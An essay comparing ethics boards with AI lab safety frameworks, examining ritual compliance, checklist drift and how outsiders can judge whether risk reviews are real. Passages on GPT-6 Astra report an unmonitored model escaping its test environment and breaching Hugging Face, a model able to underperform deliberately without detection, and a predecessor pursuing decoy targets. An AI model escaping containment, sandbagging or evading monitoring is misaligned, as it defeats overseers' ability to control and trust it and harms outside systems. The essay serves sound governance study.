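# How AI lab safety frameworks can avoid turning into ritual compliance

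## How ethics boards and AI lab safety frameworks work

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have written policies, called safety frameworks, for assessing severe risks from their models and deciding what must be in place before they proceed. In a risk review, a company applies its framework to a particular model and reaches a decision.

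Research on human subjects has a similar but much older system. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most such research before it starts. Britain and many other countries call these committees research ethics committees. IRBs have worked under federal rules for half a century, and a large literature describes how their reviews can become ritual compliance, in which people carry out the required steps in a way that could not change the decision under review. AI companies may be able to learn from that literature, but only where the two systems are alike. The biggest difference is that an IRB can stop a study on its own authority, while a lab's reviewers mostly advise the people who run the company.

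### The institutional review board

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed the course of untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The sociologist Sarah Babb, in *Regulating Human Research*, describes how the researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and did not offer them penicillin even when it had proved an effective cure. Outrage over this and similar abuses led Congress to pass the National Research Act in 1974. The Act created a commission whose Belmont Report set out the principles that still guide American research ethics. It also authorised regulations that made IRB review a condition of federally funded research on people. Since 1991 most federal departments have shared one text of those regulations, known as the Common Rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also applies similar rules to drug trials, whoever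 funds them.

Under the Common Rule, an IRB must have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist, and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. Most members are faculty volunteers, but paid specialists now do most of the work. Universities have built up offices of these specialists since the late 1990s, when federal regulators began to discipline prominent research institutions. Babb reports that most IRB decisions today never reach a meeting of academics. In a 2007 survey, the median academic medical center spent $781,224 a year on its IRB. Some institutions send studies to commercial boards instead, the largest of which charged $1,864 per study in 2018, before additional fees.

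To approve a study, the board must find that it meets every applicable criterion in the Common Rule. In plain words:

- The design is sound and exposes people to no unnecessary risk.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and to the importance of the knowledge.
- The choice of subjects is fair.
- The researchers will obtain informed consent from each subject or a legal representative.
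- They will document that consent, unless the board waives the requirement.
- Where appropriate, someone will watch the incoming data for signs of harm.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will protect privacy and confidentiality.
- People who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, have extra protection.

Under the criterion on reasonable risk, an IRB should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. Its role is to protect the people in the study, whereas a lab's safety framework is concerned almost entirely with effects on the wider public.

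How closely a study is reviewed depends on which of three routes it takes. Exempt research, which includes many surveys and analyses of public data, mostly needs no board approval once someone at the institution, often a staff member, has confirmed that it fits an exempt category. Expedited review covers studies that are of a type on a federal list and pose no more than minimal risk (roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up). The chair or a single experienced member can approve such a study but cannot reject it. All other studies go to the full board, which must meet with a majority of its members present, including at least one non-scientist.

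A trial of a new blood-pressure drug at a university hospital would need full-board review. The investigator writes a consent form and a protocol, which explains what will happen to the patients and why, and submits both to the IRB office. Staff review the file and send it back with requests for changes, for example because the consent form lacks a required element or an advertisement promises too much. Board members see the trial only after this round. Usually one or two of them read the file in depth and present it to the others. The board might discuss whether it is reasonable to take patients off an effective drug for the two weeks before the trial begins.

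The board then votes to approve the trial, require changes or reject it. Suppose it asks for a shorter gap between drugs and a clearer form. The investigator revises both, a designated member confirms the changes, and recruitment can begin, provided the FDA has not objected. The board reviews the trial again at least once a year. Between reviews, the investigator must report unanticipated problems and must get the board's approval before making any change, unless patients face an immediate hazard. The board can suspend or end the trial. The hospital's management may refuse a trial the board has approved, but it may not overrule a rejection.

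The federal Office for Human Research Protections, which regulates the boards, had only 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand IRBs when Babb visited. It usually audits an institution only after learning of a problem. Its main threat, restricting the institution's federally funded research, is a serious one for a large medical school.

### The parts of a safety framework

AI companies' safety frameworks have a similar structure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists shared elements such as conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations, and internal and external oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows in detail how these elements fit together.

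A lab's safety framework begins with threat models, which are accounts of how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks risks in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

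Each area has two capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger requirements apply. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards, such as misuse filters or protection against theft, sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the "Critical" level brings a kind of threat without ready precedent and needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

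OpenAI then runs automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, check what the automated tests found. The company tests a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold using both the test results and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

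Staff gather the results in a Capabilities Report. A companion Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives, and it commits to keeping its further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

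OpenAI, like an IRB, does not give everything a full review. A model derived from an earlier one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. The advisory group settles doubtful cases. In both systems, someone has to decide what counts as low-risk before anyone has studied it closely, and that decision determines how much scrutiny follows.

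### One model's path: GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI was already dealing with a July incident in which a different, unreleased model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

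In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was also on hold. The company now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and said this took about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

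OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it built a complete attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the host computer. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

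In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release. In one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after decoy targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

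OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document closest to a risk report on the model, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers told it to. Six days later, OpenAI amended the card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

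The review produced a finding, delays and new safeguards, but it is harder to see who weighed the reasons. *Path to Astra* presents the conclusion as what "we believe" and mentions neither a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group nor the executives who accepted one. Under its framework, OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning internally, and employees can request a summary. An IRB's minutes must record how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, and the reasons for any required change, although the board doesn't have to publish the minutes.

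The rules were also unsettled. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August, but OpenAI released Astra two weeks later under the existing one. It is debatable whether a two-week pause, followed by smaller-scale work under stricter controls, amounted to the promised halt.

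OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On November 18, the company described its current procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them, according to a Japanese news summary by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor to its April 2025 framework by early December 2026, so that framework remains in force alongside the newer procedures.

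### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version gave decisions on thresholds and deployment to the chief executive together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to make the policy work. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect directors to the board and hold no financial stake in Anthropic. The board approves changes to the policy.

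Anthropic keeps a public log of the versions of its safety framework (Anthropic, 2023). The newest as of July 2026 was version 3.3, from May 26. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite that, among other changes, dropped an earlier commitment to pause. It also introduced regular risk reports, in which the company states how risky its deployed models are as a group and why it is going ahead. Version 3.2, in April, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, but it did not give the Trust a veto over a model's release.

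Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The February 2025 version left internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve response plans. The September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that reaches such a level, and before some large-scale internal uses. The framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's Trust. At all three companies, insiders make the final decision, even where outsiders have access, as do the assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

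### What the law requires

Until recently all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

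The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is optional, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they meet the Act.

These laws leave the most important choices to the companies. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards and to follow that description, but it does not set the level of danger at which a developer must stop. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates for California's law and summarises for the EU Code. This document covers risks of a much smaller scale than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.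 OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a compliance document for California that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's duty to follow the published framework may not cover promises that appear only in a voluntary document, such as OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level.

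| | Institutional review board | AI company's risk review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A committee of at least five, mostly faculty volunteers, with one outsider and a paid staff | Employees and executives, with some outside assessors |
| Whom or what | Researchers' studies on human subjects | The company's own models |
| Who decides | The board, whose refusal management cannot overrule | Company leadership, on internal advice and under board oversight |
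| How often | Before the start, before each change, and at least yearly for studies like the drug trial | Before major releases; at OpenAI also before use by staff; at Anthropic also in regular risk reports |
| Under what compulsion | Federal regulation, backed by the threat to research funding | State and EU law on having, publishing and following a framework; thresholds and halts largely the company's choice |

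## What ritual compliance is and how to tell it from real review

In ritual compliance, reviewers complete the required steps of a review, but those steps could not change the decision. They read the file, hold the meeting and sign the form, and an inspector who compared their records with the rules would find nothing missing. However, they do not deliberate, which would mean weighing the reasons for and against a decision while they can still change it.

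Ritual compliance is different from open violation and honest error. In an open violation, a company skips a step it promised to take, and outsiders can often see that it has. Stelling and colleagues, who studied twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a published account of a model's tests and limits), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. In an honest error, people misjudge a model, which can happen even when they weigh the evidence with great care. OpenAI's chief scientist described an error of judgment when he attributed the Hugging Face breach to underestimating what the model could do.

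A routine check can still be a real one. A university employee may take ten minutes to confirm that an anonymous survey is exempt from board review, and may have given the same answer fifty times in a row. The check is still real if a survey asking named people about their crimes would have gone to the board.

### How sociologists have explained it

Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, classified the ways people adapt to their society by whether they accept its goals and whether they accept its approved means of reaching them. Conformists accept both. "Innovators" keep the goal but drop the approved means, like a wrestler who wins by a hidden foul. Ritualists keep following the rules after losing sight of the goal or giving it up as out of reach. Merton expected ritualism among people who had absorbed the rules very thoroughly but could not get what they wanted by obeying them.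 Stricter policing can catch innovators but not ritualists, because ritualists follow the rules.

Merton was describing an attitude, but ritual compliance can occur without it. We have to look at the organisation to explain how the members of an ethics board may care a great deal about patients and still hold meetings that change nothing.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations keep elaborate formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, because they bring legitimacy, even though they often have little effect on the daily work. For example, once laws, professions and public opinion demand a safety department, an organisation without one looks negligent, whether or not the department would do any good. The paper also gives the example of an economic analysis that reassures investors and that managers can point to if the plan fails,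 even if nobody in the firm reads or believes it.

Since these structures often fit the work badly, organisations keep them for show and let staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep inspection light or turn it into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies tend to go along. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and sincere, and Meyer and Rowan insist that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent". They also accept that decoupling may work well in the long run. They expect it mainly where outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools. The output of an ethics board or a lab's safety team is also hard to appraise, because it consists of harm that did not happen.

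Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory but left others to test it. Some of what they predict would also happen if the theory were wrong. For example, it predicts that organisations in one industry should look alike on paper and differ in practice. AI companies' frameworks are similar enough for METR to have listed their common elements, but they would also be similar if those elements were simply sensible.

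Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that scholars have understood decoupling too narrowly. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, as when a lab's framework requires tests before release and the staff skip them. Bromley and Powell consider a gap between means and ends more common and more serious, as when the staff run every required test but the results have little to do with how dangerous the model is. They expect internal structures to grow more complicated, reform to become constant, and resources to shift away from the organisation's core goals where people try to monitor work whose effects they cannot see.

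Ritual compliance overlaps with both kinds of decoupling. If a policy tells reviewers to weigh the risks and they only file a form saying they did, practice has departed from policy. If the policy asks only for the form, reviewers who file it comply fully, and the gap is between means and ends. That second gap can also exist without ritual. For example, if a lab holds back every model that fails a test irrelevant to danger, its review regularly changes decisions without making anyone safer.

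In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power applied the language of ritual to inspection. He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as checks modelled on the financial audit spread to medicine, teaching and the environment. In his view, an audit changes what it examines, because organisations build control systems and records to give inspectors something to inspect.

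Audits have kept multiplying despite decades of such criticism. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, attributes this to the everyday work of producing an audit trail. People who compile these records day after day come to treat them as the facts about performance, even when they know what the records leave out, and they carry the habit into new settings. Records can also make a value such as safety visible inside an organisation when it otherwise would not be, so Power does not conclude that auditing is bad in itself.

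In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) also discusses the criticism that he had "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that he drew general conclusions from places where auditing had already gone wrong. The literature on IRBs may have the same bias, since few articles are written about uneventful approvals.

### A working test, and some hard cases

These theories explain how empty review happens. To recognise it in a particular case, one can ask whether any plausible finding could have changed the decision, and whether the reviewers knew that.

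A review is ritual if every plausible finding would lead to the same decision. A plausible finding is one that competent reviewers might really have made, given what people knew at the start. A company's willingness to stop if its model started a war during testing doesn't make its review real, because that finding isn't plausible. A different decision could mean delaying a release, narrowing it or adding safeguards, as well as refusing it. An outsider normally sees only one finding and one decision per review, so they can conclude little even from a long run of approvals. The company might have approved every release whatever the reviewers found, or the findings might have been good every time.

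Reviewers' beliefs matter because people who think their findings won't count have little reason to look for problems, so they may miss bad news that management might have listened to. Reviewers may also wrongly believe that their findings will count, and argue sincerely for days over something management settled the week before. That review is still ritual compliance, because it could not change the decision.

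A board that approved every study it saw last year may still be doing real review, because applicants may have already fixed what it would have objected to. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, point out that the requirement for prior approval by itself gives researchers a reason to write a proper protocol and document consent, and should weed out the most egregious cases. IRB staff also send files back for changes before the members see them. The review is real if the board would have refused a bad plan or demanded changes. One could check by comparing first drafts with approved versions, or by asking investigators what they dropped before applying. The incentive to fix plans in advance presumably depends on applicants believing that the board would refuse bad ones, and that belief may fade if it never refuses any.

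The same ambiguity arises with AI models. OpenAI announced on a single day that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient. The announcement would look much the same whether the conclusion was never in doubt or engineers had built the safeguards because they knew the model would not pass review without them.

A very short review can also be a good one. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, notes that a lack of discussion may only mean that the proposal was straightforward. In such cases, an assessor needs to examine the sorting that put the case on the quick route. OpenAI's lighter treatment of models derived from low-risk ones counts as real review if somebody was looking for evidence of a jump in ability and such evidence would have taken a model off the quick route.

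A long report doesn't prove that a review was real either. A company might announce a launch date and sign contracts with customers, then have its safety team spend two months on a 200-page report. If no result could have moved the date, the review was ritual for the launch decision. It might still have determined which misuse filters the company switched on, so anyone calling a review ritual needs to say which decision they mean. A review can also be real when its outcome is predictable, because people can be confident that a weak model is harmless and still be ready to stop if the test results surprise them.

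The test does not detect a review that changes the wrong things. Coleman and Bouësseau describe committees that struggle to judge whether a risk is reasonable, because the answer depends on values as well as science, and instead spend most of their time on the wording of consent forms. Some critics say this may only make the forms longer and more confusing. Such a committee changes documents at nearly every meeting but may not be deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

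### Why substance is hard to measure

Applying the test requires knowing what would have happened if the findings had been different. Research on ethics review offers little help. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, looked for every empirical study that evaluated research ethics review. They screened 4,234 titles and abstracts and kept 198 studies, published from 1979 to 2014. Of these, 147 (74%) examined administrative processes, and 104 (53%) reported on the structures and procedures of boards. Only seven studied research participants, the people boards exist to protect.

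Nicholls and colleagues found sixteen studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined these terms precisely enough to measure them. They found no controlled trials of any review procedure, randomised or otherwise, and only two studies with data over time. Twelve studies used participant observation, in which researchers join the people they are studying, for instance at board meetings. The search covered only work in English up to March 2014, so it may have missed better studies and does not cover later ones. Nicholls and colleagues also mention a team that had trouble getting ethical approval to trace what became of approved studies, because it was not asking the original researchers for consent to read their applications.

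The imbalance exists because days and committee members are easy to count. Rosenfeld describes how commercial boards competed for clients on speed and ease of submission, and how this raised expectations of all boards. But IRBs have no agreed starting point for measuring turnaround time, and they don't adjust it for the difficulty of the studies, so a slow board may simply have harder cases.

Official inspections have a similar bias. When Coleman and Bouësseau were writing, federal regulators visiting an American institution read 20 to 35 randomly chosen protocols, along with minutes of meetings. The largest voluntary accreditation programme took 12 to 18 months, including two to four days on site and interviews with dozens of people. Coleman and Bouësseau grant that such checks help boards to standardise their procedures and expose boards that ignore their own rules. But the checks cannot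 establish whether review protects anyone. A board's record that it considered the risks does not show that it identified them well or weighed them sensibly. Inspectors who concentrate on structure and documents may strengthen a board's tendency to put form before substance.

Coleman and Bouësseau would instead measure outcomes, such as whether review improves participants' understanding, affects their decisions about joining, changes their experience of a study, makes research less risky or brings it closer to the local community's needs. They would also check whether researchers follow the committee's guidance. They argue for collecting this evidence but do not provide any.

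Rosenfeld objects to judging boards by the harm they prevent. He thinks a board's job is to decide whether a risk is ethically justified, while investigators and safety monitors control the harm from day to day. Measuring prevented harm would also require comparable studies that had gone ahead without review, which would be very hard to find. Coleman and Bouësseau add that injuries might rise after a country creates ethics committees because researchers have begun to study more serious diseases. Rosenfeld would rather examine whether a board treats similar studies alike and explains its exceptions. He admits that a board can be consistent when it shouldn't be, and that measures of process can turn into checklists.

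The disagreement matters less for detecting ritual than it seems to, because we can check whether researchers followed a board's guidance, and whether the board's stated reasons fit the study, without counting injuries. For AI labs, there is hardly any alternative to such checks. OpenAI's framework is about catastrophes, and we would expect a year without one under excellent review and very probably under poor review too.

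### What a framework's score can show

Outsiders judging an AI company's reviews usually have to start with its documents. In a study posted in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for doing so. They come from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers call them an aspirational benchmark.

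The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for the version of its policy that preceded the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a good deal of the shortfall isn't due to the benchmark's strictness.

On paper, the companies describe how they decide whether a model may proceed much better than how anyone might change that decision. Ten of the twelve got at least 50% in the detailed scores for setting out their decision process. Seven got 10% or less for having anyone in a position to challenge management's decisions, and all twelve got zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic earned 75% on external audit for committing to a third-party compliance review about once a year, but its policy limited that review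 to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Coleman and Bouësseau found the same limitation in the accreditation of ethics boards.

None of these scores can show whether a company's reviews are real or ritual. A company with strong private practices but a brief framework will score worse than one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that outsiders cannot tell these two companies apart without independent audits. They also gave credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality, so a company could score well for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

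Rankings depend heavily on what raters count. Stelling and colleagues marked down discretionary wording such as "we may consider", which is partly why Meta, at 21%, scored just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which drew on evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Publishing the scores may also change the documents, as Power would expect. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings could encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. SaferAI, the organisation behind the first round of these ratings, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third, though it may simply have taken good advice. Its framework scored 90% for establishing a management committee on risk, but the score doesn't measure how that committee behaves when a valuable launch is at stake. To learn that, an outsider would need internal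 records of what the reviewers found, when they reported it, what management had already promised by then, and what it did next.

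## Checklist drift: answering the form instead of the question

An ethics board has to decide whether a study's benefits justify its risks. In the blood-pressure trial described earlier, members would have to estimate how dangerous it is to take patients off a working drug for two weeks, guess how much doctors will learn, and decide whether that knowledge is worth the danger. Checklist drift happens when reviewers gradually replace a question like this with the items that are easiest to tick off.

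Checklist drift begins when somebody splits a question into items. This is sensible, because the question is too broad to answer all at once and the institution wants to treat every study the same way. Does the consent form list the side effects? Does it give an emergency phone number? Is two weeks without the drug too long?

Some of these items are much easier for a reviewer to check than others. Any board member can see that the phone number is missing, and the investigator can add it in a minute. The board needs a cardiologist and some evidence to judge the two-week gap, and its members may still disagree.

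A board with a long agenda tends to spend its time on mistakes in the form, which it can get corrected, rather than on doubts about whether the trial is worth doing, which hold up the meeting. Investigators notice which comments come back and put their own effort into the same things. After some years, even if nobody is lazy or cynical, people may treat a complete file as an acceptable study, and new members who learn the job from the form may not realise that it ever stood for anything else.

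By the previous section's working test, a review has drifted completely when a bad answer to the original question can no longer change the decision as long as the checklist items are in order. Partial drift is probably more common. It is also harder to spot because the board still changes many documents.

### What ethics boards talk about

The best direct evidence comes from Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*. Between November 2006 and July 2009, they recorded and transcribed 20 IRB meetings at ten leading academic medical centers, covering 104 studies, and read every application. For each Common Rule criterion, they checked whether anyone at the meeting raised it, excluding studies to which it did not apply or whose application had already addressed it adequately.

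| Common Rule criterion | Reviews where the application left it open | Reviews where the board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of subjects | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

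Informed consent got far more attention. Boards discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews (98%), and in 92 (88%) they raised questions about it or asked for changes.

Later writers have sometimes reported these numbers imprecisely. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues, 2016) states that boards requested changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but that figure includes reviews in which members only asked questions. The paper also states that half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. That figure presumably comes from dividing the 52 reviews without a comparison by all 104. But 13 of the applications had already made the comparison adequately, according to an interview with Lidz in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, so 52 out of 91 is the better measure.

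The results only partly fit the mechanism. Every member can read and correct a consent form, and boards hardly ever passed over it. Comparing risks with benefits is about the hardest thing a board does, and most boards didn't discuss it when the application had left it unresolved. Lidz told Relias Media that boards often take the benefit for granted, and that whether a study will teach anyone anything is a "really hard question" for them. But checking whether a trial has a plan for monitoring its data looks fairly easy, and boards skipped that about as often. They usually discussed how to minimise risk and protect vulnerable people, which takes judgement, so habit may matter as much as ease. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show whether attention moved towards consent over time or these boards had always worked this way.

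When a board doesn't discuss a criterion, it may also be because nobody saw a problem. Rosenfeld's point that a straightforward proposal needs little discussion could apply here. A board that spends twenty minutes on a trial's dangers and then approves it has in some sense compared risks with benefits, even if no one said so.

The study's design answers part of this objection. Lidz and his colleagues counted a board's silence on a matter only when the application had left it open. They also observed full-board meetings, which many of the simplest studies never reach. If neither the file nor the discussion contains a comparison, members have made it at most in their heads, where their colleagues cannot challenge it. The decision may still be right, but the board has not deliberated about that criterion. The counts may also overstate how much the boards deliberated, since raising a matter was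 enough to count as discussing it. In two reviews, members brought up how to minimise risk but never settled it.

Still, the researchers judged for themselves which applications were adequate, and we cannot tell from their counts whether a fuller discussion would have changed any decision. About half of the boards they approached declined to take part. Those that agreed were at some of the best-funded medical centers in the country, and boards that let outsiders record them are probably not the worst. The recordings are also more than seventeen years old.

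Lidz told Relias Media that his team was "consistently impressed with the quality of the discussions", though they sometimes failed to cover everything. This fits the idea that drift can happen among conscientious people. In *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013), a trade article on the study, one board member recognised the pattern and described spending all their time "fussing about the wording of the consent form". Lidz replied that people don't read 18-page consent forms and doubted that such a form protects anybody.

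Templates can make this worse. At a workshop that Bloss and colleagues held for eleven researchers and IRB professionals, participants noted that investigators often write consent forms to fit an institutional template, which may prompt them to include irrelevant material. This makes the study harder to understand, even though the form is easier to check. The workshop collected ideas and did not measure how often this happens.

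### Different boards, same study

Ethics boards often treat the same study differently, which suggests they may not all be answering the same question. Nicholls and colleagues collected 198 studies of ethics review, 61 of which examined variation between boards. Several of those that compared boards with existing rules found that boards interpreted the same guidelines differently. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who studies IRBs, says in *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* that even boards within one institution review the same study differently. No rule settles, for example, whether paying a participant $100 is acceptable and $150 is undue influence.

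However, disagreement between boards is weak evidence of drift, because boards may disagree about a difficult study even after thinking hard about it, and they will agree if they tick the same boxes.

*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a case in which review boards disagreed very little. Nurses at 14 hospitals filled in anonymous pocket cards about small failures in their daily work. A coordinating center in San Antonio gave every hospital the same protocol, consent form and model application. All 14 obtained approval without revising the protocol or consent form, after an average of 14 working days. Twelve used expedited review and two took the study to a full board.

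The boards differed mainly over paperwork. The coordinating center's board had accepted verbal consent, and one hospital adopted that board's approval. Of the 13 boards that reviewed the study themselves, 12 still required a consent form (the paper's abstract gives a slightly lower number).

Patel and colleagues credit the shared materials for the smooth approvals, but the boards may also have agreed because the study was plainly low-risk. Since the hospitals mostly had to copy the supplied answers into their own forms, it is hard to tell whether the 13 boards independently judged the study sound or were responding to the same well-completed application. The hospitals and their boards did address at least one concern that went beyond the form. They kept supervisors out of the consent process because nurses might find it hard to refuse a request from their own supervisor.

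### Test scores and conclusions at AI labs

A lab's risk review starts from a broad question, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Labs split that question into tests, many of which are benchmarks (fixed sets of questions that produce a score). A lab can run a benchmark quickly and report the result, but it is much harder to say what a score of 59% implies about whether the model could help somebody make a weapon.

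*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to one another, cover what a test measures, how the company ran and graded it, how humans perform on it, and how the company interprets the results.

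In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately. All three researchers then resolved disagreements over the scores in a meeting and invited the companies to object.

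For its best-reported benchmark, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. If we take the best practice of any company on each criterion, the three together at least partly met 16 of 23.

None of the three companies met the remaining seven. For example, none gave a sample question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most here because it is close to the working test for ritual compliance. Unless a company says this, outsiders can't tell whether any result would have changed its conclusion.

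OpenAI sets indicative scores in advance, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests. Reed and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer holistic judgement to fixed rules. But they object that the companies don't explain how the separate results would combine into a higher or lower judgement of risk. They suggest that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would raise or lower that judgement, which staff could depart from as they learned more.

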